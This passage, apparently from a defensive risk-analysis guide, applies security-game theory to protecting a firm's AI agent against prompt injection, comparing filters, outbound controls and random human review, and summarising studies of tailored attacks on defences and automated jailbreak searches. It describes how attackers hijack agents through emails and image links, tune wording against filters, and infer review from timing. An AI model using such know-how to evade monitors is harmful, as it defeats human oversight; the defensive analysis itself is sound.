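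| Medium: chance of a leak | 0.059 | 0.02 to 0.15 | $80,000 to $132,000 |
| Low: chance of a leak | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.04 | $91,000 to $130,000 |
| Low: campaigns per year | 20 | 5 to 80 | $92,000 to $109,000 |
| Low: average loss per leak | $50,000 | $10,000 to $150,000 | $91,000 to $104,000 |

The number of high-level campaigns contributes by far the most to the uncertainty in the total, because the firm knows it least well. Doubling any of the three high-level inputs would have the same effect on the total, since the formula multiplies them. More testing would narrow the range for a high-level attacker's chance of success, but even knowing that chance exactly would leave most of the uncertainty. The firm would learn more by asking similar companies, its software supplier and its insurer how often organised groups have attacked agents like its own.

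This check misses combinations, such as a year with more attackers who are also more successful. Monte Carlo sampling covers them. Using it, Murray and colleagues found that their four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk, so no single piece of research would have settled their estimates. The firm's case differs because its ranges for frequency are much wider than its ranges for success.

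The firm should also enter averages, not the most likely values. If 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 high-level campaigns a year were equally plausible, the average would be 0.21, about twice the middle value. Using the average would raise the expected annual loss with controls from $95,000 to $166,000.

### Are such numbers false precision?

A critic could call an expected loss of $95,000 a guess multiplied by a guess, made to look like a measurement by the dollar sign. The sensitivity check supports this criticism, since one doubtful input can more than triple the total. The inputs to other models of agent risk are no firmer. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) says that experts assigned its input values, which still need calibration against real deployments.

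Wider ranges would not fix the formula if it omits something important. It treats the frequency of attacks as fixed, but attackers who succeed often may attract others. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they hold defences constant while attackers improve, and that their method handles rare catastrophic losses poorly because people find these hard to estimate. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

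*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defends such estimates on the grounds that numbers show where people disagree and can be shown to be wrong. Nobody can check a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and yearly losses stay flat, its makers have to find the mistake.

This is a good argument for writing down the inputs, but it does not make the total reliable. Suppose two managers both call the risk from criminal groups "high", but one expects a campaign every 50 years and the other expects one every two years. Those frequencies put the firm's expected loss at $42,000 and $363,000 respectively. The managers might never notice that they disagree unless they write the frequencies down. They would then know what to find out, though not yet who is right.

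Uncertain numbers can also be good enough for a particular decision. If no criminal group ever attacked the firm, the outbound controls would still save about $180,000 a year in losses from low and medium campaigns. If those campaigns were also as infrequent as the firm's lowest estimates, the saving would be about $45,000. If the controls cost $20,000 a year, the firm can buy them without knowing how often criminal groups attack. If they cost $150,000, the decision depends on frequencies that the firm has only guessed, and it should try to improve those guesses first.

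## Choosing defences when the attacker can see them

The outbound controls are only one of the defences the small firm could buy. To compare them, it has to predict how attackers will respond to each. Suppose it controls only one of the two exits, by restricting what the agent can mail and to whom. A tester who follows a single route, in by email and out by mail, would see a medium attacker's chance of success fall from 0.21 to 0.015. But an attacker who finds that exit closed can use an image link instead, so the chance across all routes falls only from 0.344 to 0.213. (These figures, like all the firm's, are illustrative.)

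A Stackelberg security game builds this response into the choice of defence, because the attacker picks a target only after seeing the defender's plan.

### How the game works

*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes the version that security forces have used. The defender has a list of targets and too few resources, such as patrols, to guard them all. The plan gives each target a coverage, the probability that an attack on it meets an active check.

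Each target has four payoffs. Two are what the defender and the attacker get if the attack meets a check, and two are what they get if it does not. In the paper's example, the attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one, while the defender loses 20 or gains 5. If the coverage is c, the attacker expects to gain

30 × (1 − c) − 10 × c = 30 − 40c.

This is positive only while c is below 0.75. With more coverage, an attacker who can stay away will do so, even though the target is still unguarded up to a quarter of the time.

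The attacker's best response is the most profitable choice given the defender's plan. The defender works out the best response to each possible plan and picks the plan whose best response does the least harm. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a check is there, not on where the other patrols are, so the analyst needs four numbers per target instead of one for every possible arrangement of patrols.

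Commitment means that the attacker may know the probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day. If police follow a fixed schedule and always check the north road on Mondays, an attacker who has watched for a few weeks will come by another road. If they choose the road at random each morning, the attacker can learn how often they check each road but not which one they will check tomorrow. Jain and colleagues compare this to rock, paper, scissors, where a player who has to announce a single move in advance always loses, but announcing that each move has a one-in-three chance doesn't help the opponent.

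### Spreading one reviewer over three targets

Suppose the firm later lets its agents work on payments and source code as well as the customer database. It would lose 10 units from a successful attack on the database, 6 from one on payments and 3 from one on the source code. Each system produces 20 sensitive actions a day, and the firm's one reviewer can check only 20 a day across all three, so the three coverages can add up to at most 1. Assume for now that the reviewer recognises every attack and that the game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the firm loses. All these values are illustrative.

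The attacker's expected gain at each target is its value times one minus its coverage, and the firm wants to make the largest of these gains as small as possible. If one guarded target offered more than another, the firm could improve the plan by moving some coverage to it. In the best plan, therefore, all the guarded targets are equally attractive. With only the database and payments guarded,

10 × (1 − c) = 6 × (1 − (1 − c)) = 6c,

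which gives c = 0.625 for the database, 0.375 for payments and an expected loss of 3.75. The source code needs no coverage, because an attacker gains only 3 by taking it unopposed.

| Plan | Database | Payments | Source code | Attacker's best target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | Database or payments | 3.75 |
| In proportion to value | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | Database | 4.74 |
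| Top target only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Payments | 6 |
| Equal shares | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Database | 6.67 |

Coverage in proportion to value spends almost a sixth of the reviewer's time on source code, which no rational attacker would choose. Guarding only the database makes it completely safe, but the attacker then targets payments. The best plan also depends on the reviewer choosing at random. If the reviewer covered the database on five days out of every eight in a fixed order, the frequencies would be the same, but an attacker who had learned the order would wait for an unguarded day and take the full 10.

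The zero-sum assumption is cautious because the resulting plan limits the expected loss to 3.75 whatever the attacker wants. Suppose the firm instead believes that its attacker is a thief who values payments at 10, the database at 4 and the source code at 3. It could then use coverages of 0.70 for payments, 0.27 for the database and 0.03 for the source code. If the firm is right, payments would still be the thief's best target by a small margin, and the expected loss would be 1.8. But if the attacker actually wanted the database, the expected loss would be 7.3.

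### The record at Los Angeles airport and with the air marshals

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such a game since August 2007. A program called ARMOR chooses which inbound roads get vehicle checkpoints and which of the eight terminals get dog patrols. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the police previously ran one checkpoint a day, moving it through a fixed, repeating sequence of locations. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that the police can override ARMOR's schedule, but Jain and colleagues report that the police have chosen not to. In October 2009, the US Federal Air Marshal Service began a limited trial of a related program, IRIS, which assigns marshals to international flights.

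Nobody has measured how many attacks these programs prevented. Taylor and colleagues point out that this would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without them. A trial that alternated between the old and new schedules would not give a reliable count either. Jain and colleagues note that everything else would have to stay constant for months, and that attackers who saw the police switch methods would behave differently from attackers who faced only one.

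The available field data are records of what officers found at checkpoints. Officers detected 30 drug-related offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into the increase, because a larger budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once, and they now moved them during the day. Drug offences are also a poor proxy for attacks on an airport, since most people carrying drugs have probably not studied the checkpoints.

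Simulations show a large advantage for the game's schedules. Using payoffs that experts had estimated for the airport, Jain and colleagues compared the game's schedules with ones that gave every terminal an equal chance of a dog patrol. Three dog teams that followed the game's schedule earned the police an average score of 1.11, while six teams on an equal-chance schedule earned −1.47. For air marshals on 2,571 flights, with invented payoffs, equal-chance schedules achieved 81% of the optimised score. These comparisons show how much a defender can lose by ignoring the value of targets, but they assume that the payoffs are right and that attackers respond as the model predicts.

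In another simulation, each attacker watched the checkpoints for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedule with a fixed rotation and with random choices that never repeated a road two days running, a pattern they had found in the old schedules. Both alternatives did worse than ARMOR, so even a small restriction on a random schedule can give an attacker a pattern to exploit.

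The best evidence about human attackers comes from laboratory games. Taylor and colleagues describe experiments in which people played a pirate-and-treasure game for money and saw none, some or all of the defender's plan. In every condition, ARMOR's plan beat one that guarded each target with equal probability, often by a wide margin, even though people do not always choose the best response. Plans that exploited people's typical mistakes did even better against some players. The volunteers had little in common with terrorists, but the result suggests that the method does not depend on perfectly rational opponents.

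The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves before beginning the trial, but did not disclose the results. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites cost-benefit studies for the claim that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. Milind Tambe, one of Kim's co-authors, helped develop ARMOR and IRIS.

### Targets, resources and observation for an AI agent

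An airport has few terminals, but an agent can make an enormous number of different tool calls. The air marshals had a similar problem, because entering four payoffs for each of 2,571 flights would have taken 10,284 numbers. IRIS instead calculates the payoffs from attributes of each flight, which reduced the entries to 114. A firm could likewise score tool calls by the system they touch, the number of records involved and whether the recipient is outside the company.

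Attacks that reach several targets are harder to deal with. In the game, the attacker picks only one, but a hijacked agent might read the database and then make a payment. Kim and colleagues list this as an open problem because many tasks for AI systems consist of linked steps. The firm could treat each chain of steps as a target, which would make the list of targets longer, or group systems that the same agent can reach.

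The fit is worst for resources. A police dog can be in only one terminal at a time, but a program that compares each email's recipient with a permitted list can easily check every message. The firm should leave such a program on, because random checks make sense only when it cannot check everything. For an AI agent, the scarce resources are human attention, customers' tolerance of delay and people's tolerance of false alarms.

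False alarms can quickly use up reviewers' attention. Suppose the support agent receives 500 emails a day and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, or about 1,825 a year. If campaigns at the three attacker levels send 3, 15 and 300 emails each, the firm would receive about 120 malicious emails a year at the attack frequencies assumed earlier. Even if the filter caught all of them, 15 out of 16 alarms would be false. Checking the alarms at three minutes each would take nearly 100 hours a year, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 15 harmless emails may well dismiss a malicious one too.

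The best plan changes if reviewers miss some attacks. If the reviewer in the coverage example recognises only 80% of the attacks that come up for review, the best coverage becomes 0.69 for the database and 0.31 for payments, and the expected loss rises from 3.75 to 4.5. The expected loss also depends on the number of honest actions. If the database produced 40 sensitive actions a day, and payments and source code ten each, the lowest expected loss a perfect reviewer with time for 20 could achieve would be 5.3. Theory does not yet fully cover unreliable checks. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies for strategic opponents but leaves noisy or partial verification to future work.

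Attackers can also observe defences to different degrees. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, compare an attacker who knows exactly where a company has placed its intrusion sensors, one who knows only the probabilities of where they are, and one who knows nothing about their placement. They regard the first case, the Stackelberg game, as the pessimistic one. An attacker who emails a support agent is usually somewhere in between, because they can practise on a copy of the agent but cannot see which actions the reviewer reads. They might still work this out from the timing if reviewed replies take an hour and others take a minute.

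The firm should assume that attackers will eventually learn about any control that is always on, because it responds the same way to every probe. It can keep the reviewer's daily choices secret as long as they are random. Kouam and Rass allow the defender only fixed plans, on the grounds that companies find randomised plans hard to put into practice. That restriction makes no difference for a control that checks every action. For the reviewer in the coverage example, the best fixed plan is to guard the database every day, which raises the loss against an observant attacker from 3.75 to 6.

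Repeated attempts also weaken random review. An attacker stopped at an airport checkpoint rarely gets a second chance, but someone who emails an agent can try again from a new address. With a coverage of 0.625 at the database, each attempt has a 0.375 chance of escaping review. If the choices of what to review are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts escapes is 90%. Random review, like any other form of detection, therefore protects the firm only if one detected attempt ends the campaign.

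### A filter or outbound controls

Most defences a small firm can buy for its agent are always on, so the firm mainly has to choose which fixed controls to use. The attacker still moves second, so for each control the firm works out what an attacker at each level would do after seeing it, then compares the remaining losses.

Suppose the alternative to the outbound controls is a filter designed to detect injections in emails and web pages. It reduces the chance of a hijack through either channel by 90% for a low attacker, 50% for a medium one and 10% for a high one. The medium attacker's chance of hijacking the agent is then 1 − (0.85 × 0.925) = 0.214. Both exits remain open, so the chance of a leak is 0.214 × 0.85 = 0.182. The table compares the two defences, using the same illustrative attack frequencies and losses as before.

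| | Low | Medium | High | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.071 | 0.344 | 0.745 | $357,000 |
| Filter | 0.007 | 0.182 | 0.692 | $218,000 |
| Outbound controls | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.334 | $95,000 |

A test with low-level attackers would barely distinguish the two defences. In 600 campaigns, the firm would expect about four leaks with the filter and three with the outbound controls. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need to run roughly 15,000 campaigns against each defence, compared with about 110 using medium-level attackers and about 30 using high-level ones. A firm that tested only with published attacks might buy the filter because it was easier to install, and would lose an extra $123,000 a year.

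The filter loses its value against skilled attackers because they can practise on a copy of it until they find wording it misses. The outbound controls also lose effectiveness against them, but more slowly, since clever wording does not add an address to the list of permitted recipients. On these figures the outbound controls leave less risk at every level, so the firm can rank the two without knowing how common each kind of attacker is.

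That ranking depends on the attack tree being complete. If the agent can also open any web address, which is the overlooked exit considered earlier, a medium attacker succeeds with probability 0.232 against the outbound controls and 0.198 against the filter. Outbound controls help however the attack gets in, and a filter on incoming text helps against every exit, including those the firm has overlooked.

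### Defences that stop the agent from working

The firm also has to count the work it loses by using a defence. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for 65 setups, each using one to four of 13 published defences against indirect prompt injection. They ran every setup on the same AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. For three of the setups that combined defences, they also wrote attacks using knowledge of the defences and the order in which they ran.

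| | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 15 s | 13.3% | – |
| Marks outside text, restricts tools | 77.5% | 23 s | 0.4% | 8% |
| Checks actions, cleans returned text | 50.0% | 935 s | 0.0% | 11% |
| Four defences: marks text, cleans it twice, checks actions | 5.0% | 11 s | 0.0% | 8% |

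All three combinations looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. Tailored attacks succeeded in 8% to 11% of runs, depending on the combination, and the four defences together did no better than the two that mark text and restrict tools. With 100 attacked runs for each combination, the difference between 8% and 11% could easily be chance.

The four-defence combination blocked the fixed attacks largely because the agent barely worked, completing only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences. In a related test, one defence marked outside text by adding characters to it. This turned the file number "3" into a name that did not exist, so the agent could not find the file. Preserving the information that later defences needed raised the combination's completion rate from 5% to 35%, still less than half the undefended agent's rate.

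The second combination took more than 15 minutes per task on average, which might be acceptable for answering customer email but not for live chat. By contrast, restricting the available tools while marking outside text used 40% fewer tokens than running the agent with no defence.

These success rates would probably be lower on a newer model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the fixed attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 0.8% succeeded even without a defence. The comparison between defences is more useful to the firm than the rates themselves. Because of lost work, the defender's payoff in the game depends on the plan even when nobody attacks, whereas the airport model counted only the outcome of an attack.

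### Proposals and tests for AI systems

Kim and colleagues propose security games for three stages of an AI model's life. During training, an auditor would decide which human feedback to recheck, knowing that a dishonest contributor might learn which samples tend to go unchecked. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which corrupting 1% to 5% of such feedback changed a model's outputs. Before release, an evaluator would divide limited reviewer time among areas such as coding, medicine and law. After release, a company would decide which of its models should handle which tasks, given their different costs and weaknesses.

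None of this has been tested. The paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and contains no experiments. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate the payoffs, or how to combine human reviewers and weaker AI models that make different kinds of mistakes. It assumes that the attacker can see the defences and defends this as a conservative choice, because a plan that works when part of it leaks should also work when nothing does.

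They also suggest letting the attacker represent ordinary failures, which is harder to justify because accidental mistakes are not aimed at the place with the fewest reviewers. In the coverage example, if accidents were equally likely to hit each of the three systems, the best plan against an attacker would give an average loss of 3.5 per accident, while guarding only the database would give 3.0. A firm that treats accidents as attacks will spread its reviewer across too many systems, so it should estimate the risks from accidents and attacks separately.

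Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply the game to testing and repair. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws before attackers do and on repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain per day × search productivity ÷ cost of effort.

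Suppose, for illustration, that the right-hand side is 0.1, with rates measured per day. If testers take 20 days on average to find a flaw and repairs take two days, the left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The attacker then keeps searching and wins the race with probability 1 − √(0.025 ÷ 0.1) = 0.5. Cutting the testers' search to five days, or the repair to half a day, would raise the left-hand side to 0.1 and deter the attacker. Majumdar and Chavan also prove that deterrence can cost the defender more than it is worth.

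In the model, repair deters attacks because the attacker earns money for each day the flaw stays open. This assumption fits an attacker who keeps using a hijacked agent, but a thief can copy customer records in minutes, so a quick repair would take away little of the gain. The paper's results are based on proofs and numerical examples, with no data from real attacks.

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) tested a defence they call the Purple Agent because it combines the work of red teams, who attack, and blue teams, who defend. After each harmless exchange, it simulates messages that an attacker might send next and tries them on the model. It stores any that would succeed, along with any that have already succeeded, and blocks new messages that are very close to them in meaning.

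The attacker was an automated search that built on messages the model had not refused. A stronger version concentrated on the most promising ones. Against DeepSeek-V3, the stronger version found an average of 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it. The defence helped less as the search went on, cutting the number of jailbreaks by 71% over 50 rounds, 62% over 100 and 50% over 200. The reduction also varied between models. Over 100 rounds, it was 42% for Qwen-Plus, 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for Llama 3.1 70B.

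Even with the defence, 39 jailbreaks got through in 200 rounds, so a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed. The search was also not fully adaptive, because it did not adjust its messages to avoid the blocking rule, for example by making each one differ more from the last. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence rarely interferes with normal use, but they report no test on honest requests.

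The experiments covered chat jailbreaks, not agents with tools, so the firm would have to find out whether simulating a stranger's next email to the support agent can reveal an injection in time, and how many honest customers the blocking rule would turn away.

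## Defending against several kinds of attacker at once

The best plan for the firm's reviewer, with a coverage of 0.625 for the database and 0.375 for payments, assumed that the reviewer recognises every attack. But a skilled attacker can make a malicious action look routine, so a check that stops a novice may miss an expert. The firm has to choose one plan for both without knowing which will attack next.

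Game theorists call this a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender knows the possible types of attacker and how common each is, but not which type will attack next. Each type has its own best response to the defender's plan, and the defender chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss across the types.

### Novices and experts

Suppose a check always stops a novice but stops an expert only half the time. The illustrative values are still 10 for the database, 6 for payments and 3 for the source code. At a target with value v and coverage c, a novice expects to gain v × (1 − c), and an expert v × (1 − c/2).

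Under the original plan, a novice expects 3.75 from either the database or payments. An expert expects 10 × (1 − 0.3125) = 6.875 from the database and only 4.875 from payments, so experts attack the database. The best plan against experts alone makes these two targets equally attractive to them:

10 × (1 − c/2) = 6 × (1 − (1 − c)/2),

which gives c = 0.875 for the database and an expected loss of 5.625. But this leaves payments with a coverage of only 0.125, and a novice who attacks payments expects to gain 5.25.

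| Database / payments | Loss to a novice | Loss to an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 / 0.375 | 3.75 | 6.875 |
| 0.875 / 0.125 | 5.25 | 5.625 |

For any plan between these two, novices attack payments and experts attack the database. The firm loses 6c to a novice and 10 − 5c to an expert, where c is the database's coverage. Moving coverage from payments to the database raises the loss to novices by 6 per unit and lowers the loss to experts by 5 per unit. If experts carry a share w of the weight, this lowers the average loss when 5w > 6(1 − w), which means w must exceed 6/11, or about 55%. The firm should use the first plan below that share and the second above it. The average loss changes linearly between the two plans, so no compromise has a lower average loss than the better of them.

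Each attacker type's weight is its number of attacks times the loss per successful attack. If low-level attackers are novices and the rest are experts, the firm's earlier illustrative estimates of campaigns and losses imply that experts run fewer than 10% of campaigns but account for 37.5% of the weight, so the firm should keep the first plan. If criminal groups attacked 0.5 times a year, the top of the firm's range, experts would account for 58% of the weight and the second plan would be slightly better, with an expected loss of 5.47 instead of 5.57. A wrong choice adds much to the expected loss only when the experts' true share is far from 55%, and a rough estimate is then enough to choose correctly.

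### Why more types are harder to compute

With one type of attacker, the defender can use a method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006. For each target, the method finds the best plan among those that would lead the attacker to choose that target, and then it keeps the best of these plans. With several types, it has to consider every combination of targets that the types could choose. With three targets, two types give nine combinations, but 14 types give almost 4.8 million. The general problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every large game.

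*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) introduced DOBSS, a faster exact algorithm that the Los Angeles airport program ARMOR uses. Because each attacker type chooses independently, the defender's expected loss is the weighted sum of the losses to each type. DOBSS therefore needs only one yes-or-no variable for each target and type, or 42 for three targets and 14 types. The number of possible combinations does not change, but the solver can usually rule out large groups of them without checking each one.

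Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on games in which a patrol protects houses from several types of robber. With two houses and 14 types, two older methods took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older methods could solve games with at most five types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under seven minutes.

The small firm has three attacker levels and three targets, which makes 27 combinations, so any computer can find the firm's best plan. Adding attacker types would add more estimation work than computation, because the firm would have to estimate the frequency, loss and success rates for each type.

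### Attackers who don't always pick the best target

The calculation so far assumes that every attacker finds the most profitable target. According to Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, most of the early security programs, including ARMOR and IRIS, made the same assumption. Quantal response is a common alternative, in which attackers usually pick good targets but sometimes make mistakes. The chance that an attacker picks a target is proportional to

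e^(λ × expected gain),

where λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches the best response. With λ = 1, an expert facing the firm's original plan would attack the database 86% of the time, payments 12% and the source code 2%. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so a firm can't take it from a study that scores targets from 1 to 10 and use it with losses in dollars.

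In a zero-sum game, attackers' mistakes can only help the defender, so the firm's coverage plan is safe against imprecise attackers. When the two sides value targets differently, a mistake can hurt both. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, calculated where to place decoys on a simulated network of eight machines with real software flaws. The defender's best achievable score was worse against a less rational attacker with λ = 0.5 (−51.2) than against a perfectly rational one (−48.9).

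The main evidence that quantal response helps comes from games with people. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports 11,102 games played by 547 people. In the main experiment, players chose which of eight targets to attack, knowing the payoffs and each target's coverage, which is the chance that one of three guards would be there. The standard quantal model, based on expected gain, fitted the players' choices in 8 of 100 test games. A version based on a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty fitted them in 51. In that version, raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points deterred players as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points, where the maximum reward was 10.

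The researchers compared a plan based on this improved model with one from MATCH, a robust method that doesn't predict attackers' mistakes. If an attacker chooses a poor target, MATCH keeps the defender's extra loss within a set multiple of the gain the attacker gives up. The plan based on the behaviour model did significantly better in 13 of 22 games and worse in one. But when the researchers improved MATCH with the same information about behaviour, the behaviour model's plan won only five games to MATCH's three, so most of its advantage came from knowing how people choose. The researchers had also picked games in which the competing plans differed, so the choice of method probably matters less in a typical game.

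Nguyen and colleagues also tested current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. These participants chose more rationally than the online workers, but the plan based on the behaviour model still beat one that assumed perfect rationality. Rahman and colleagues identify PROTECT, a program that plans patrols for the US Coast Guard, as the first real-world use of quantal response.

The firm should be careful about applying these results to attacks on its agent, because its attackers may use AI to choose targets and can learn from failed attempts. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) points out that earlier models were trained on attackers' past choices but did not account for how attackers adapt after a success or failure. The firm could instead let its test attackers choose among the three systems on the copy of its agent, record what they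 pick, and repeat the test after they have had time to learn.

### Plans that depend on how the attacker breaks a tie

A good plan often makes several targets equally attractive to the attacker, and then the result can depend on which one the attacker picks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two targets, A and B. A defender has one guard and loses 1 if a thief succeeds at either target. The thief values A at 3 and B at 1, and gains nothing if caught. The standard solution, known as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, covers A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25, so the thief expects 0.75 from either. It assumes that the thief picks A, which gives the defender an expected loss of 0.25. If the thief picks B instead, the expected loss is 0.75.

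The usual justification for this assumption is that the defender can move a little coverage from A to B, so that the thief strictly prefers A. With coverages of 0.74 and 0.26, the thief expects 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, and the defender's expected loss is only 0.26. This works if the thief chooses perfectly and the defender knows the thief's values. But a thief with λ = 2 would pick B 48% of the time, and one who valued A at 2.8 instead of 3 would always pick B.

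Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this problem is typical. If both players' payoffs come from a continuous random distribution, with probability one the best plan is either a fixed choice or an unstable random mixture. A mixture is unstable if the attacker has another equally good response that is worse for the defender. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to security games, whose rules force many payoffs to be equal, but the example of the thief shows that they can have the same problem. Zero-sum games are always stable, because any two targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. The firm's coverage plan therefore avoids this problem as long as the firm assumes that each type of attacker gains what the firm loses.

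Rahman and colleagues measured how much a defender loses by relying on favourable ties. In one version of their 16-machine network, the standard plan was predicted to score −63.1 but scored only about −80 against attackers who chose by quantal response. A plan that allowed for such attackers beat the standard one in all 144 combinations of assumed and true λ they tried. They describe it as insurance against a wrong model of the attacker, and it also worked against most attackers who made other kinds of mistakes. Of 18 simulated attackers, it did better than the standard plan against 12, about equally well against two, and slightly worse against four who mostly or always went for a single best target.

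The benefit was often small. In another version of the 16-machine network, the gain was at most 0.49 on a score of about −77. The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from a separate set of games with rescaled payoffs, and the percentages depend on where zero falls on the scale. The consistency of the gains is better evidence for the method than their size.

Ties also mean that a more accurate estimate can lead to a worse result. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* for defenders who have to predict something that attackers already know. In the two-target game, suppose the defender estimates the value of A to the thief and then follows the standard solution. An estimate of 3.1 leads to slightly too much coverage of A, so the thief attacks B and the expected loss is 0.76. An estimate of 2 leaves A the more attractive target,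 and the expected loss is 0.33. The second estimate is ten times further from the true value of 3 but leads to less than half the loss. A defender who is unsure should therefore check the effect of estimating too high and too low, and leave a margin on the side where an error causes the greater loss.

### Attackers who mislead the defender

A defender can try to learn what attackers want by watching what they attack, but Gan and colleagues show that an attacker who expects this can exploit it. If the thief behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to cover both targets equally. The thief then attacks A and expects to gain 1.5 instead of 0.75, while the defender's expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

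They prove that an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the maximin plan, which minimises the loss in the worst case. The defender could have calculated that plan without learning anything about the attacker, so the deception removes all the benefit of learning. To counter this, the defender can commit in advance to a rule for using what it learns. For example, it could always cover B slightly less than in the learned plan. The thief would then have to attack B to keep up the pretence, and would gain only about 0.5, less than by behaving honestly. In simulations, such rules made little difference when attackers could imitate only random types, but the best rule helped a great deal when they could also imitate an opponent in a zero-sum game.

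This analysis assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence. A thief who needs to copy the customer database only once has no reason to, and fake attempts on an email agent take almost no effort. If such a thief sends a series of clumsy attacks on payments, the firm might conclude that its attackers mainly want payments and switch to the plan it considered earlier for a thief who prefers payments. The expected loss from the real attack on the database would then be 7.3 instead of 3.75. The firm should therefore give little weight to failed attempts that took little effort when it decides where to put its reviewer.

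### Planning for the average, the worst or the least regret

A Bayesian plan minimises the average loss, so it needs weights for the types. A worst-case plan needs only a list of types and minimises the loss to the most damaging one. A least-regret plan minimises the largest difference between the loss to a type and what the firm would have lost if it had known that type in advance. In the novice-expert example, the two differences are 6c − 3.75 and (10 − 5c) − 5.625, where c is the database's coverage, and they are equal when c is about 0.739.

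| Rule | Database / payments | Loss to a novice | Loss to an expert | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, experts below 55% | 0.625 / 0.375 | 3.75 | 6.875 | 1.25 |
| Worst case (also average, experts above 55%) | 0.875 / 0.125 | 5.25 | 5.625 | 1.5 |
| Least regret | 0.739 / 0.261 | 4.43 | 6.31 | 0.68 |

The firm loses 22% more than necessary if it plans for the average and every attacker turns out to be an expert, and 40% more than necessary if it plans for the worst and meets only novices. The least-regret plan limits the excess loss to 0.68 in either case, but it is the best plan for a known mix only at the switch point of 55%. At the firm's own estimate of 37.5%, its expected loss is 5.13, compared with 4.92 for the average plan and 5.39 for the worst-case plan.

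The average rule suits frequent attacks with affordable losses, such as refund fraud by malicious customers, because the firm can count them and its losses will roughly even out over time. The worst-case rule suits a loss that the firm could not survive, but one attacker on the list can make it useless. If the firm added a state agency that the reviewer never stops, the worst-case loss would be 10 under every plan, so the rule would rank all plans equally. Adding the agency would not affect the least-regret rule, since every plan does equally well against it. Least regret suits a firm that trusts its list of attackers but has no idea how common they are. Attackers can't manipulate the plan through the worst-case or least-regret rule as long as the list and payoffs don't come from watching attackers.

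The rules sometimes agree, as when they rank the outbound controls above the filter. Rahman and colleagues also found almost no difference between planning for the average case and planning for the worst case over a range of λ. However, their attackers differed only in how precisely they chose targets, whereas the novices and experts in the coverage example prefer different targets.

The firm can also limit the comparison to mixes it considers plausible. If criminal groups attack between 0.02 and 0.5 times a year and its other estimates are right, experts account for between 31% and 58% of the weight. Across that range, the original plan of 0.625 and 0.375 is either the best or within about 0.10 of the best, so the firm can keep it without knowing exactly how often criminal groups attack.

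## Finding where further defence stops paying

The plans for the reviewer divided a fixed amount of checking among three systems. The firm also has to decide how much checking to buy, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Both decisions depend on the marginal return, which is the loss prevented by the next dollar spent. Spending more makes sense as long as that return is greater than a dollar.

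### Falling returns in the coverage example

The illustrative values are still 10 for the database, 6 for payments and 3 for the source code, and the reviewer again recognises every attack. One unit of coverage takes all of one reviewer's time.

| Total coverage | Systems guarded | Expected loss | Loss avoided per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Database | falls from 10 to 6 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | Database and payments | falls from 6 to 3 | 3.75 |
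| 1.2 to 3 | All three | falls from 3 to 0 | 1.67 |

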